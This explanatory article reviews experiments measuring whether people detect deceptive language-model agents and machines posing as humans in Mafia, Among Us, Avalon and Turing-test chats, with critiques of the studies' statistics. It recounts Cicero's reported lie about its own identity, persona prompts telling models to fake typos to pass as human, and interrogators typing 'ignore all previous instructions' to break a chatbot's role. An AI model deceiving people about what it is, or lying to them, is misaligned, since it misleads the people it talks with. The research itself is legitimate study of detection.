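# Detecting machine deception in mixed groups of humans and language models

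## What does it mean to detect machine deception in a mixed group?

A mixed group is one in which people and language-model agents take part in the same game or discussion. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a program that writes by predicting how a text will continue. A language-model agent is a model set up to choose messages, votes or moves over many turns. Researchers place these agents among people in situations where some members have a reason to mislead the rest, then measure who deceives whom and who notices. The usual setting is a party game such as Mafia, in which a few secret killers try to convince the other players that they are innocent.

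*Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) prints the first half-minute of one such game, played in an online chat room. The game manager announces two minutes of discussion. A player called Morgan asks the others to "please call me stanley" and then has to explain the pun. Rowan, Ashton and Gray say hello. Eighteen seconds in, a player called Jackie writes "i am still thinking about stanley being named first here", and a little later adds that it is still figuring out its thoughts. Morgan challenges Jackie, writing "Jackie still thinking? we just started".

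Jackie is an agent running on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and is secretly one of the mafia. The people in the chat know that one player is a machine, but not which one. Each game in the study had one agent among an average of just under eight players.

Morgan's remark could lead to two different suspicions. Jackie may sound odd because Jackie is a bot, or may be stalling because Jackie is a killer. Experiments on mixed groups measure both, and their results are hard to understand if the reader confuses the two.

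### Deception, lies and vagueness

*AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI systems that have misled people, defines deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" for the sake of some outcome other than the truth. The word "systematic" excludes accidents. Language models often state falsehoods by mistake. For example, an agent that mixes up two players' names has misinformed the group without deceiving it.

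The definition also doesn't mention what the system believes or wants. Park and colleagues explain in their 2023 preprint that they left this out deliberately, because it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs and goals at all. They ask instead whether the behaviour would count as deceptive in a human. The controversy matters less in a game like Mafia, because the rules set the agent's goal. Jackie's prompt (the instructions the model receives) gives the role and the winning condition but contains no instruction to lie.

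Lying is narrower than deceiving. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar tells another person something the liar believes is false, intending that person to believe it. In one of the entry's examples, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him last night. Mary is trying to deceive her boyfriend, but she has not lied, because she believes what she said.

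A person or a model can deceive others with a false statement, a true one, or silence, but only if the others are misled. A killer whose denials convince nobody has lied but has not deceived anyone. An experimenter who wants to measure deception therefore has to look at the listeners as well as the speaker.

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, sort misleading talk into falsification, concealment and equivocation, with examples from the game Among Us. A killer falsifies when it claims to have been in the medical bay but was actually in the electrical room. A player conceals when it says "I finished my tasks quickly" and leaves out the murder that happened nearby. Equivocation is vague or noncommittal speech that misleads without stating a falsehood, as when a player says it was near the storage room earlier but didn't really see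 what happened.

The last two are serious too. Fallis argues in *Lying and omissions* that half-truths and omissions can be as common and as dangerous as outright lies, and equivocation was by far the most common form of deception in Milkowski and Weninger's games. Checking statements against the facts will catch falsification but miss most other deception.

### Identity, role and message

An observer of a mixed group may be trying to find out any of the following.

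- Identity detection is judging whether a group member is a human or a machine.
- Role detection is judging whether a member holds the deceptive role, whatever its nature.
- Lie detection is judging whether a particular message is meant to mislead. The name is a little loose, because it covers equivocation and half-truths as well as lies in the philosophers' sense.

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. Suppose seven people and one machine play Mafia, and two of the eight players are randomly assigned to be mafia. The machine will be mafia in one game out of four, so a player who correctly identifies it and votes it out for being a machine will eliminate an innocent player three times out of four.

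A player's role also does not determine whether a particular message is deceptive. Mafia players spend much of their time saying hello and making harmless remarks, and an innocent player may bluff to provoke a reaction. Jackie's line about still figuring things out shows how hard it can be to judge a single message. Mafia players know everyone's role, so the puzzlement could be a pose, but it could just as easily be filler from a small model instructed to keep its messages short and casual, and we cannot tell which from the chat log.

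Sometimes the lie is about the speaker's identity. Cicero, a system that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, once went offline for ten minutes during a game against people because its infrastructure had failed. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend, which Park and colleagues call a bald-faced lie.

### The games

Most of the experiments use hidden-role games, in which an informed minority conceals its role from the majority.

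In Mafia, each player is secretly assigned to be either mafia or a bystander, and only the mafia know who is who. Each day, everyone argues about who the mafia are and votes one player out. Each night, the mafia privately choose a bystander to eliminate. The bystanders win by voting out all the mafia, and the mafia win by outnumbering the bystanders or, in many versions, by equalling their number. Werewolf is the same game with a different theme, and many versions of both add special roles, such as a seer who can learn one player's allegiance each night. When language models play, the software must enforce the secrecy. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), a study of Mafia games among model agents, a bystander agent receives only the daytime talk and the roles of eliminated players, while a mafia agent also receives the night-time talk and every player's role.

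In Avalon, five to ten players form teams for a series of missions, and nobody is eliminated. A leader proposes a team, everyone votes openly on the proposal, and the team members then secretly play a card for success or failure. One failure card is normally enough to make the mission fail, and the first side to take three missions wins. With some exceptions for special roles, the evil players know each other, and one good player, Merlin, knows who they are. Merlin has to guide the good side discreetly, because the evil side can still win at the end by naming Merlin. This gives a player on the good side something to hide, which makes it harder to infer guilt from evasive behaviour.

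In the video game Among Us, crewmates carry out tasks around a map while one or more impostors kill them. When somebody finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors talk and then vote on whom to eject. Crewmates win by finishing the tasks or ejecting every impostor, and impostors win when they equal the crewmates in number. In the text version that Milkowski and Weninger used, agents see only what is near them, such as who else is in the room, so a meeting can include real eyewitness testimony, which a basic game of Mafia rarely offers.

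These games suit the purpose because the experimenter assigns the roles and so knows who was trying to mislead whom, which nobody can know for certain in an ordinary group chat. The players have also agreed to a game in which lying is allowed, so the study doesn't require lying to unsuspecting people. Finally, the votes provide a record of what the group believed, which can be compared with what its members said.

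That record is flawed because mafia players vote tactically, so their votes reveal little about what they believe. Honest players also vote for bad reasons. Eckhaus and colleagues found that groups tended to vote out whoever had talked the most. The answer key is limited too. It gives each player's role but doesn't label individual messages, so somebody still has to decide which lines were meant to mislead.

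### Chance level, accuracy, precision and recall

Interpreting a detection score requires a chance level, the score that random guessing would reach, which depends on the number of possible answers. After each game, Eckhaus and colleagues asked the human players which player had been the agent, and 59.6% answered correctly. They present this as evidence that people struggle to detect the agent, but they report no chance level.

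A person in an eight-player game has seven candidates to choose from, so a blind guess succeeds about 14% of the time, and in a twelve-player game about 9%. At 59.6%, the players did roughly four times better than guessing, though against a small 2024 model. That score would be close to chance only if the question were yes-or-no. The players were still wrong in two cases out of five, so the agent was not obvious.

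Role detection in the same eight-player game has a different chance level. A bystander who votes at random among the seven other players, two of whom are mafia, picks a mafia member 29% of the time. This probability changes with every elimination.

Accuracy, precision and recall become necessary once an observer can accuse any number of players. Suppose again that there are eight players, two of them mafia, and that an observer who reads the chat accuses three players, one of them correctly.

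- Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct. The observer is right about one mafia member and about the four bystanders left unaccused, which makes five out of eight, or 62.5%.
- Precision is the share of accusations that are correct, here one out of three.
- Recall is the share of the actual mafia whom the observer caught, here one out of two.

A second observer who accuses nobody is right about all six bystanders. That gives an accuracy of 75%, higher than the first observer's, but a recall of zero. Accusing three players at random would give an average precision of 25% and an average recall of 37.5%, so the first observer did slightly better than chance on both. When liars or lies are rare, readers can learn very little from accuracy alone.

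### From model-only games to mixed groups

Early studies of language models in these games often had no human players. *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) introduced a text game in which players search a four-room house for the key to get out, while one of them is assigned to kill the others. After each murder, the survivors make one statement each and then vote on whom to banish. Every player was an OpenAI model, either GPT-3 (in the small Ada or larger Curie version), GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

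O'Gara ran the game with and without discussion to isolate its effect. When GPT-3 Curie played all the parts, the group banished the killer in 33% of games without discussion and 55% of games with it, so discussion helped the innocent side overall. But eyewitnesses, who already knew who the killer was, voted correctly 82% of the time without discussion and only 70% with it. O'Gara attributes this drop to the killer's lies.

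That is plausible, but there is a more mundane explanation. Discussion makes the prompt longer, and a weak model may lose track of what it saw. O'Gara also sometimes had to cut the earliest turns to fit GPT-3's limits. GPT-3.5 eyewitnesses, playing with other GPT-3.5 agents, voted correctly every time, with or without discussion.

O'Gara also found that the more advanced model was harder to banish as the killer in 18 of 24 comparisons. This pattern is only suggestive, because the 24 comparisons all come from the same 16 pairings of killer and victims, so they overlap heavily, and because GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on most measures.

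None of these results can show how well a model deceives people. A vote cast by GPT-3 Curie measures what sways GPT-3 Curie, and the eyewitness result changed completely when a different model played. A person who had watched a murder would presumably not forget it after one denial, but might fall for a friendly manner that has no effect on a model's vote. The model-only games can't show which of these errors is larger, so we can't tell whether the results overstate or understate a model's ability to deceive people.

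Model-only games also tend to remove the difficulties of a real group chat. Eckhaus and colleagues note that in earlier studies of social deduction games, models spoke in turns, whereas people in a chat room interrupt, go quiet and notice who is slow to answer. They also cite Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that simulations in which a single model writes every speaker's part do well in controlled settings but struggle when information is unevenly spread among the participants. Hidden-role games depend on this uneven spread of information. Model-only games also can't test identity detection, because every player is a machine.

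O'Gara put *Hoodwinked* online, invited readers to play against GPT-3.5 and promised a follow-up study on deceiving humans. Three years later, Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games of Among Us in which Llama 3.2 played every part, and ended their study by calling for mixed groups of people and agents, "like a modified Turing test for strategic and deceptive communication". Their proposal differs greatly from the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation. In their version, everyone expects deceit, and the test measures how well an agent can mislead the people around it or catch them misleading others. Eckhaus and colleagues had already made a small start in 2025, with 21 games involving 64 people.

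## How are the experiments designed?

Anyone who wants to run a bigger study than that has to make several choices before the first game. Some seem minor, such as what to tell people when they arrive, but each one affects what researchers can conclude from the votes.

### Who plays, and on which side

Putting a single agent in each game, as Eckhaus and colleagues did, keeps the conversation mostly human and makes the agent hard to find by guessing. But it also means that most of the data is about people. In their study, the agent wrote only 211 of the 2,558 messages.

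In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), three to five middle-school students chatted with an equal number of agents running on GPT-4o mini, each impersonating one of the students. In a group of four students and four agents, a student who accuses another player at random picks a machine 57% of the time, compared with 14% when only one of the eight players is an agent. A score of 60%, well above chance in the Mafia study, would be barely above chance here.

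The ratio of people to agents can also change how people behave, so a finding from a group with one machine may not hold in a group with ten. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 20 repeatedly chose between two roads, each of which slowed as more players took it. Nobody had a reason to deceive anyone, but as the share of agents grew, the agents crowded onto one road and people increasingly took the other. In groups with 15 agents and five people, the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' 80.

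Experiments also differ in which side the machines play. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, put them on the good side. In their Avalon games, three agents and one person tried to identify two evil human players. This design can show how well machines catch human liars, but not how well they lie.

Assigning roles at random fixes that problem but wastes games, since a single agent would be mafia in only about five of 21 eight-player games with two mafia each. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) fixed the split instead in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*. Each time an agent joined a team of people for ten games, it played five as a werewolf and five as a villager.

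### What the players know

Experiments differ in how much they disclose to participants about the machines in their group. Rahimirad and colleagues did not tell their players that machines were present. Eckhaus and colleagues told theirs that one player was a machine, but not which one. In Xu and colleagues' study, players knew exactly which participants were machines.

An experiment can't measure whether players can identify the machine if they already know which member it is, and any general distrust of machines can affect their votes. Players who know only that a machine is present are looking for both the machine and the mafia at the same time.

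Conversation is most natural when participants aren't told that a machine may be present, but then the experimenter can only ask about machines afterwards. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Who are you?*, a study of a game where a judge chats with two anonymous players and decides which one is a particular friend. Their agent, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, sometimes played the friend and sometimes an impostor. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected it. The researchers warn that the question may have prompted some of those answers. They also have no figure for how many people would have suspected a machine when everyone was human.

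Agents also need some idea of who else is in the group, and a model has to guess if the prompt leaves this out. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) uses prompts that describe the other players as all AI, all human, a mixture, or unknown.

### Talk, pay and repeated play

In Xu and colleagues' Werewolf games, players spoke in turn, which is easy to run but doesn't reproduce the timing of a real group chat. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) notes that earlier Werewolf agents decided what to say but not whether to speak, and introduces an agent that decides both.

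Free chat is more realistic, but a model can reply faster than anyone can type, so experimenters slow it down. Eckhaus and colleagues added a delay of one second per word. Wellyanto and colleagues' agent took a nearly constant 25 seconds to reply, close to the human median of 26, and none of the six suspicious participants mentioned timing. These delays deliberately make detection harder, so the measured detection rates apply to slowed models. A model replying at its normal speed would presumably be easier to spot.

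Nearly all mixed-group studies use text, which hides faces and voices. *Verbal Werewolf* (2025) gives its agents synthetic speech, and *Lies We Can See* (2026) studies verbal and non-verbal deception among agents in a visual version of Among Us. Speech and visuals offer more clues to deception, but a synthetic voice might also reveal that a speaker is a machine before it has said anything misleading.

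Pay affects how hard people try. In Wellyanto and colleagues' all-human games, a correct judge and the real friend earned $5 each, while an impostor who fooled the judge earned $10. Anyone who won no rounds earned nothing. Xu and colleagues paid a flat $10 an hour, which gives a bored participant little reason to lie well. If the people aren't trying, the model, which doesn't get bored, will look better than it is.

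People also learn from one game to the next. Eckhaus and colleagues' participants played 2.25 games on average, with new character names each time to make players harder to track. But the agent may write the same way in every game, so players could still recognise it by its style. Xu and colleagues had each team play 30 games in a row and shuffled the order of games with and without agents, so that practice would not favour either kind.

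### Crossing nature, role and disclosure

A full design would independently vary whether each member is human or machine, whether that member is deceptive or honest, and what the group knows about that member.

Suppose every game of Mafia has eight players, two of them mafia, and the experimenter follows one player. That player is either a person or a machine, and either mafia or a bystander. The other seven are people. The experimenter either tells the group nothing about machines, tells them that one player may be a machine, or tells them truthfully whether the followed player is one. The second option says "may" because half of the games contain no machine. This gives twelve conditions, and the experimenter assigns games to them at random.

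The simplest outcome to compare is the share of human bystanders who vote for the player on the first day, before eliminations change the group. Here are some invented results for a single level of disclosure.

| The player is | Votes when mafia | Votes when bystander | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| A machine | 40% | 35% | 5 points |

In the bystander column, innocent machines attract far more votes than innocent people, so the group is suspicious of machines whatever they do. Anyone who ran only the mafia conditions would see machines attract more votes and wrongly conclude that they are worse liars than people. The difference in votes between roles is the better measure of role detection. Being mafia adds 15 points to the vote against a person and only 5 to the vote against a machine, so this group is worse at telling guilty from innocent among machines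 than among people.

Experimenters can measure how much the label matters by changing what participants are told about a player while keeping the player the same. If a machine attracts 35% of the votes when participants haven't been told about machines and 50% when they all know it is one, the extra 15 points come from the label rather than from what the machine wrote. Labeling some people as machines could isolate the effect further, but it would require lying to participants.

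The games in which the player is a person also serve as an all-human control, which is needed to measure how often people mistake a human for a machine. If players name the machine in 60% of mixed games, but 50% of them would call some human a machine in an all-human game, they are more willing to accuse than the 60% alone would indicate.

The control also shows how hard the game is. Rahimirad and colleagues' main agent, GRAIL, helped its side win 67% of games against human opponents. The study had no all-human good team, so we can't tell whether four people would have done as well. Xu and colleagues did have their teams play without agents. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studies a repeated game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. It keeps the rules for communication fixed and swaps the AI partner for a human one.

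Comparing all-human games with all-machine games is not enough to show whether machines lie better, because the innocent players differ as well as the liars. *Hidden in Plain Text* compares 28 human Mafia games with 35 games among GPT-4o agents, and an automated detector identified the mafia less accurately in the machine games. The agents playing mafia may have lied better, or the agents playing bystanders may have been worse at drawing them out.

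### Carrot-Parsnip, a stripped-down game

Carrot-Parsnip is a much simpler game than Mafia, with no night-time killings or special powers. One of the five players is secretly the Parsnip, and the other four are Carrots. Everyone speaks once in each of three rounds, in a shuffled order, and then the group votes. A player who gets three or more votes is eliminated, and the Carrots win only if that player is the Parsnip.

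The Parsnip's only task is to blend in. The Carrots have only the conversation to help them identify it, so votes that beat chance must reflect something in what was said or the order of speaking. With GPT-4o mini playing every role, a game costs two or three cents and takes about two minutes.

The chance level depends on how random guessing is defined. If the group always eliminated someone at random, the Carrots would win 20% of games. If each Carrot voted independently for a random other player, the Parsnip would get three votes only about 5% of the time. GPT-4o mini's Carrots won 63 of 250 games, or 25%, which is a little above the first rate and well above the second.

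Small details of the design can also produce false clues. In early trials, models tended to suspect whoever spoke last in the first round because that player hadn't said anything yet. The game's designer had to forbid this reasoning.

Carrot-Parsnip also provides a small real example of crossing an outsider's nature with its role. Four copies of Grok 4.1 Fast played with one copy of Claude Haiku 3, an older and weaker model. The Groks might have voted against Haiku simply because it sounded different, so half of the games had no Parsnip, and the players were told only that this was possible. The group eliminated Haiku in 23 of 50 games when it was the Parsnip and in 5 of 50 when it was a Carrot, so its role clearly mattered. Sounding different may have mattered a little too, since the Groks never eliminated one of their own in the games without a Parsnip. The same test would work with four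 people and a machine.

### How many games are enough?

The 211 messages from Eckhaus and colleagues' agent come from 21 games, and messages from the same game are not independent. They share a role, a set of opponents and the group's running jokes, so the tenth adds much less evidence than the first. A standard correction divides the number of messages by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of messages per game and ρ is the correlation between messages in the same game. With ten messages per game, the 211 messages are equivalent to about 57 independent ones if the correlation is 0.3, and to 21 if it is perfect.

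Votes within a game aren't independent either, because players use the discussion to influence each other's votes. The game is therefore the natural unit to count. Even games aren't fully independent when the same people keep playing. Xu and colleagues' 600 games with teams of people came from only 20 teams, so a cautious analyst would treat each team as the unit.

Now suppose that people win 50% of their games as mafia and machines win 60%. How many games would it take to detect the difference? The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference, which correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve. The number of games needed for each kind of player is

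n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385.

That makes 770 games in total. Detecting a difference of 5 points instead of 10 would take about four times as many games, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the win rates.

People would have to fill 5,775 seats across 770 eight-player games. If each game lasts 15 minutes, as in Eckhaus and colleagues' study, and players earn $10 an hour, wages would come to about $14,000. That is manageable, but it would be hard to get enough people online at the same time for every game.

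Existing studies are far smaller. Rahimirad and colleagues compared 15 games with GRAIL against 15 with agents running on OpenAI's o4-mini. The win rates were 67% and 27%, a 40-point gap that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). In Wellyanto and colleagues' study, judges chose the machine over a human impostor in 7 rounds out of 10, which is also compatible with guessing (p = 0.34). Small studies can detect very large effects but easily miss smaller ones, so a null result from one is weak evidence that there is no effect.

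Researchers can need fewer games if they have the same team play under every condition, which cancels out some of the differences between teams. They can also measure the share of votes against a player, which gives more information than a win or a loss.

### Consent and debriefing

Players who accept being lied to in a game haven't thereby agreed to let the experimenter mislead them about who the other players are.

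When participants know that machines are taking part, ordinary consent covers most of the ethical concerns. Xu and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the game involves deception, that the agent might make dishonest statements, and that they could leave at any time. Schumacher and colleagues, who worked with children, told them about the machines and obtained parental consent and the students' assent.

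To hide the agents from participants, Rahimirad and colleagues ran two six-player games at once in a computer lab, each with three people and three agents. If only three people had been in the room, they would have known that the other players were machines. Instead, participants saw six people and assumed that they were all in one game. Some participants still noticed something non-human.

Wellyanto and colleagues needed a separate ethics protocol to hide their agent. They included an all-human round to keep up the pretence. In another round, they told two participants they were playing each other when each was facing the agent and the friend it was imitating. Participants received $10 for every round with a hidden machine, whatever the outcome, so nobody lost money to an opponent they hadn't agreed to play.

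Both teams questioned participants before telling them the truth. The order matters because someone who has just learned that a player was a machine may remember having suspected it all along. Rahimirad and colleagues then asked participants to sign a second consent form, and used data only from those who did. People in covert field experiments, by contrast, may not know they're in a study.

A study may also affect people who don't play and so aren't debriefed. Wellyanto and colleagues' agent drew on ten years of one researcher's private messages, including conversations with people who had no part in the experiment. A facilitator watched live every game that included the agent, ready to stop it if the agent revealed private details such as a friend's name, which never happened.

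## Can people tell which group members are machines?

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to test whether a machine can pass as a person. He began with a party game in which a man and a woman answer written questions from an interrogator, who tries to tell which is which. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version researchers run today, an interrogator exchanges text messages with two witnesses, one human and one machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

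Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. UC San Diego, which runs a public version of the Turing test, states the prediction as computers fooling people at least 30% of the time. According to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), later writers often treat about 70% as the pass mark, although Turing never set one. That mark would be lenient, since an interrogator who guesses at random between two witnesses is right half the time.

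### Turing tests with language models

*Human or Not?* (2023), an early test, was an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted one-on-one with strangers for two minutes at a time and then said whether each stranger was a person or a bot. They were right 68% of the time overall and 60% when the stranger was a bot, according to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026). *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* reports 62% for the bots. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

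Some players made the task harder by pretending to be bots. The bots had instructions to use slang, make spelling mistakes, stick to a back story and leave the chat if offended. AI21 Labs' *Play “Human or Not?” yourself* describes many players asking about the weather or the latest news, expecting a bot to know nothing recent. These questions were an unreliable test because most of the bots had internet access.

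An interrogator who meets one witness at a time can also lean towards one answer. For example, one who always answers "human" will identify every person correctly but miss every bot. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), interrogators each questioned one witness for five minutes and judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time. That figure reflects both how human GPT-4 seemed and how readily the interrogators said "human".

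Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, removed this problem by bringing back the second witness. They recruited 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each round, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which one was human.

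Jones and Bergen mainly tested GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, each with and without a persona. The basic prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt also told it to act as an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* quotes parts of the persona prompt, including instructions to spell badly, type mostly in lower case and never write a full sentence "when a word or two will do". For comparison, Jones and Bergen also tested GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

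| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators judge the machine to be the human about half the time, they can't tell the two apart. When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators picked the real human in only 27% of games, well below the 50% expected by chance. They evidently noticed some difference between the witnesses but took it as a sign that the machine was the human.

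Without the persona, GPT-4.5 was much easier to spot. Undergraduates correctly chose the human over it in 72% of games, close to the figure in Turing's prediction. The prompt made far more difference than the choice between GPT-4.5 and Llama, so a detection rate for GPT-4.5 is hard to interpret unless we know its prompt.

The undergraduates did better than the Prolific workers against every machine. They asked more questions about logic and maths, but they also did better with almost every other kind of question. They may have found it easier to recognise a fellow student, although Jones and Bergen gave the models the current list of psychology courses to reduce that advantage. Knowing a lot about language models or using chatbots often did not consistently help either group.

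Five minutes may be too short to expose a machine, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then. The conversations contained nearly three times as many messages, but GPT-5 still reached the 50% mark.

### Finding the machine in a group chat

In Jones and Bergen's study, the witnesses could not see each other's conversations. In a group chat, everyone can read every message, so a machine has plenty of human writing to copy. People can also watch how a member reacts to somebody else's joke, and compare impressions with each other.

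In the Turing Game, two people and one chatbot share a chat with no time limit. Each person has to decide which of the other two players is the machine, and the people win only if both are right. The game opened to the public at the Ars Electronica Festival in September 2024, according to the abstract of *The Turing Game*. Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues published early results in a workshop volume, *ToM4AI 2025* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025).

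People won 76% of the games that ended in a verdict. The two people in a game won only if both were right, so they would have won 25% of the time by guessing independently. For the same reason, at least 76% of the individual verdicts in those games must have been correct.

The result looks weaker if we include unfinished games. People won 48% of all games, the machines won 15%, and people gave up in about a quarter. The remaining 12% or so are unexplained. If people tended to give up when they couldn't decide, the 76% figure overstates their ability. But even if we count every unfinished game as a failure, people did almost twice as well as they would have by guessing.

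People won more often in longer games, with their win rate levelling off at about 80% after two to three minutes. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that time limits force people to guess. But players chose when to vote, so the quick votes may have come from careless players rather than a lack of time. The quality of the players also mattered, as a bot called AllTalker won 25% of its games, but only 12% when the researchers gave more weight to games between people with good records.

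The machine was harder to identify in the Mafia games that Eckhaus and colleagues ran, because each person had about seven other players to choose from and was busy with the game. At the end, 59.6% of people's answers about which player was the machine were correct, compared with about 15% expected by chance.

That agent, which played as Jackie in the game with the Morgan Stanley pun, uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both to decide when to speak and to write its messages. A scheduler gives the model the chat so far, with the time of each message, and the model chooses whether to wait or send something. The prompt encourages the agent to talk if it has written less than 1/*n* of the messages, where *n* is the number of remaining players, and tells it to let others have their turn if it has written more. When the model chooses to send, a second prompt instructs it to write one short, casual sentence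 in the style of the recent messages.

The agent's last step before posting a message is a typing delay of one second per word. It doesn't revise the message if somebody else speaks during the delay. Its messages averaged almost 11 words, so a typical one was about 11 seconds out of date when it appeared. People also post late replies in a fast chat, so a late reply doesn't necessarily reveal that the agent is a machine.

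The scheduler gave the agent roughly human timing. The agent sent an average of 4.3 messages in each daytime discussion, compared with 4.5 for a person, and the gaps between its messages were similar to people's but slightly more regular. After learning which player had been the agent, people rated its timing 3.2 out of 5 but its overall resemblance to a human only 2.6. Knowing that it was a machine may have lowered both scores.

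The agent's wording was less convincing. Eckhaus and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.98 for a classifier they trained to separate its messages from people's. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*), and a perfect score is 1.

This 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Eckhaus and colleagues don't mention testing the classifier on messages they left out of its training. They first used a model called BGE-M3 to convert each message into 1,024 numbers. With that many numbers to combine, a classifier can fit 2,558 messages closely even if the labels are meaningless.

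The paper also doesn't say whether the F1 score is for the agent's messages or for people's. People wrote 92% of the messages, so a classifier that labelled every message as human would have a precision of 0.92, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.96 on people's messages. A fair test would train the classifier on some games, test it on others and report the score for the agent's messages.

### How good is 72%?

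In an experiment called TuringHotel, Di Maio and colleagues put 17 people and 19 agents in chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time, without telling them how many machines were in the room. Afterwards, both the people and the agents had to identify the humans. The agents ran on four fairly small open models: gpt-oss-20b, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Dolphin3.0-Llama3.1-8B.

People's accuracy was 0.721, which Di Maio and colleagues compare with a chance level of 0.125. They explain that an answer counts as correct only if it names all of the humans and nobody else. Each judge labels three other members as human or machine, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible answers, and a random guess has a 1 in 8 chance of being correct. On this reading, people were right almost six times as often as they would have been by guessing.

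But Di Maio and colleagues also report a precision of 0.500 and a recall of 0.658, which describe labels for individual members rather than complete answers. Suppose that the accuracy describes individual labels too, and that all three scores come from the same pool of labels. Call "human" the positive class, so that labelling a machine as human is a false positive. A precision of 0.5 means that half of the "human" labels were correct, so the number of false positives (FP) equals the number of true positives (TP). With TN for the machines that judges labelled correctly and N for all labels,

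accuracy = (TP + TN) ÷ N = (FP + TN) ÷ N.

FP + TN is the number of machines, so the accuracy of 0.721 is the share of machines among the members that people judged. Someone who labelled every member a machine would get the same score.

The three published scores are enough to work out what 1,000 labels would look like.

| | Labelled human | Labelled machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 184 | 95 | 279 |
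| Machines | 184 | 537 | 721 |

The judges had some ability to tell humans from machines. They recognised 66% of the humans and about 75% of the machines. Someone who called everyone a machine would recognise none of the humans. The average of the two rates, 70%, is a fairer summary than accuracy, and guessing at random would give 50%.

The paper's text treats humans as the positive class, but the caption to its chart of these scores uses machines. If the caption is right, people recognised 66% of the machines and about 75% of the humans, and the average is still 70%.

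The accuracy probably describes individual labels, because Di Maio and colleagues also break it down by the model behind each machine, which would make little sense for answers about a whole room. Even for whole-room answers, a baseline of 0.125 would be too low. If 72% of the other members were machines and the rooms were randomly mixed, a judge who always answered "no humans" would be right about 37% of the time. Di Maio and colleagues don't report the number of rooms or judgements, so we can't calculate a margin of error for any of these figures.

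The machines were also not well prepared to pass as people. The sample prompts open by telling the model it is an AI assistant. One adds only that it is lazy, and another gives it the persona of a 62-year-old librarian with a formal, explanatory tone. A 70% detection rate against these agents is weak evidence of how often people would detect an agent with a prompt like GPT-4.5's.

### What gives a machine away

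Machines in these groups tended to write more than people did. In TuringHotel, people averaged 5.3 words per message. The agents sent about 3.5 times as many messages, and their messages were more than three times as long. Eckhaus and colleagues' agent averaged 10.7 words per message, compared with 4.2 for people, even though its prompt asked for very short messages. Jackie opened with ten words about Stanley in a chat where most people had only said "hello" or "hi".

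Yet message length doesn't explain which machines people caught. Dolphin's messages in TuringHotel were about twice as long as the other models', but people's accuracy varied only between 64% and 74% across the four models. Spelling fits the results a little better, though four models are too few to establish a pattern. People made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the agents. The larger Qwen model, which misspelled words almost as often as people, was the hardest to identify, while gpt-oss-20b made the fewest mistakes and was the easiest.

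Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment most often justified their verdicts by the witnesses' style, and some took a typo as a sign of a human. A machine can easily fake typos, and GPT-4.5's persona prompt included an instruction to make them. Interrogators were more accurate when they considered how a witness handled questions, such as whether it always asked one back, or whether it didn't know something that any AI should know.

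Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, though asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from a great deal of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a common way of trying to make a chatbot abandon its assigned role. Few people tried this, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. Typing nonsense would also be risky in Mafia, where other players may think the person is a killer trying to change the subject.

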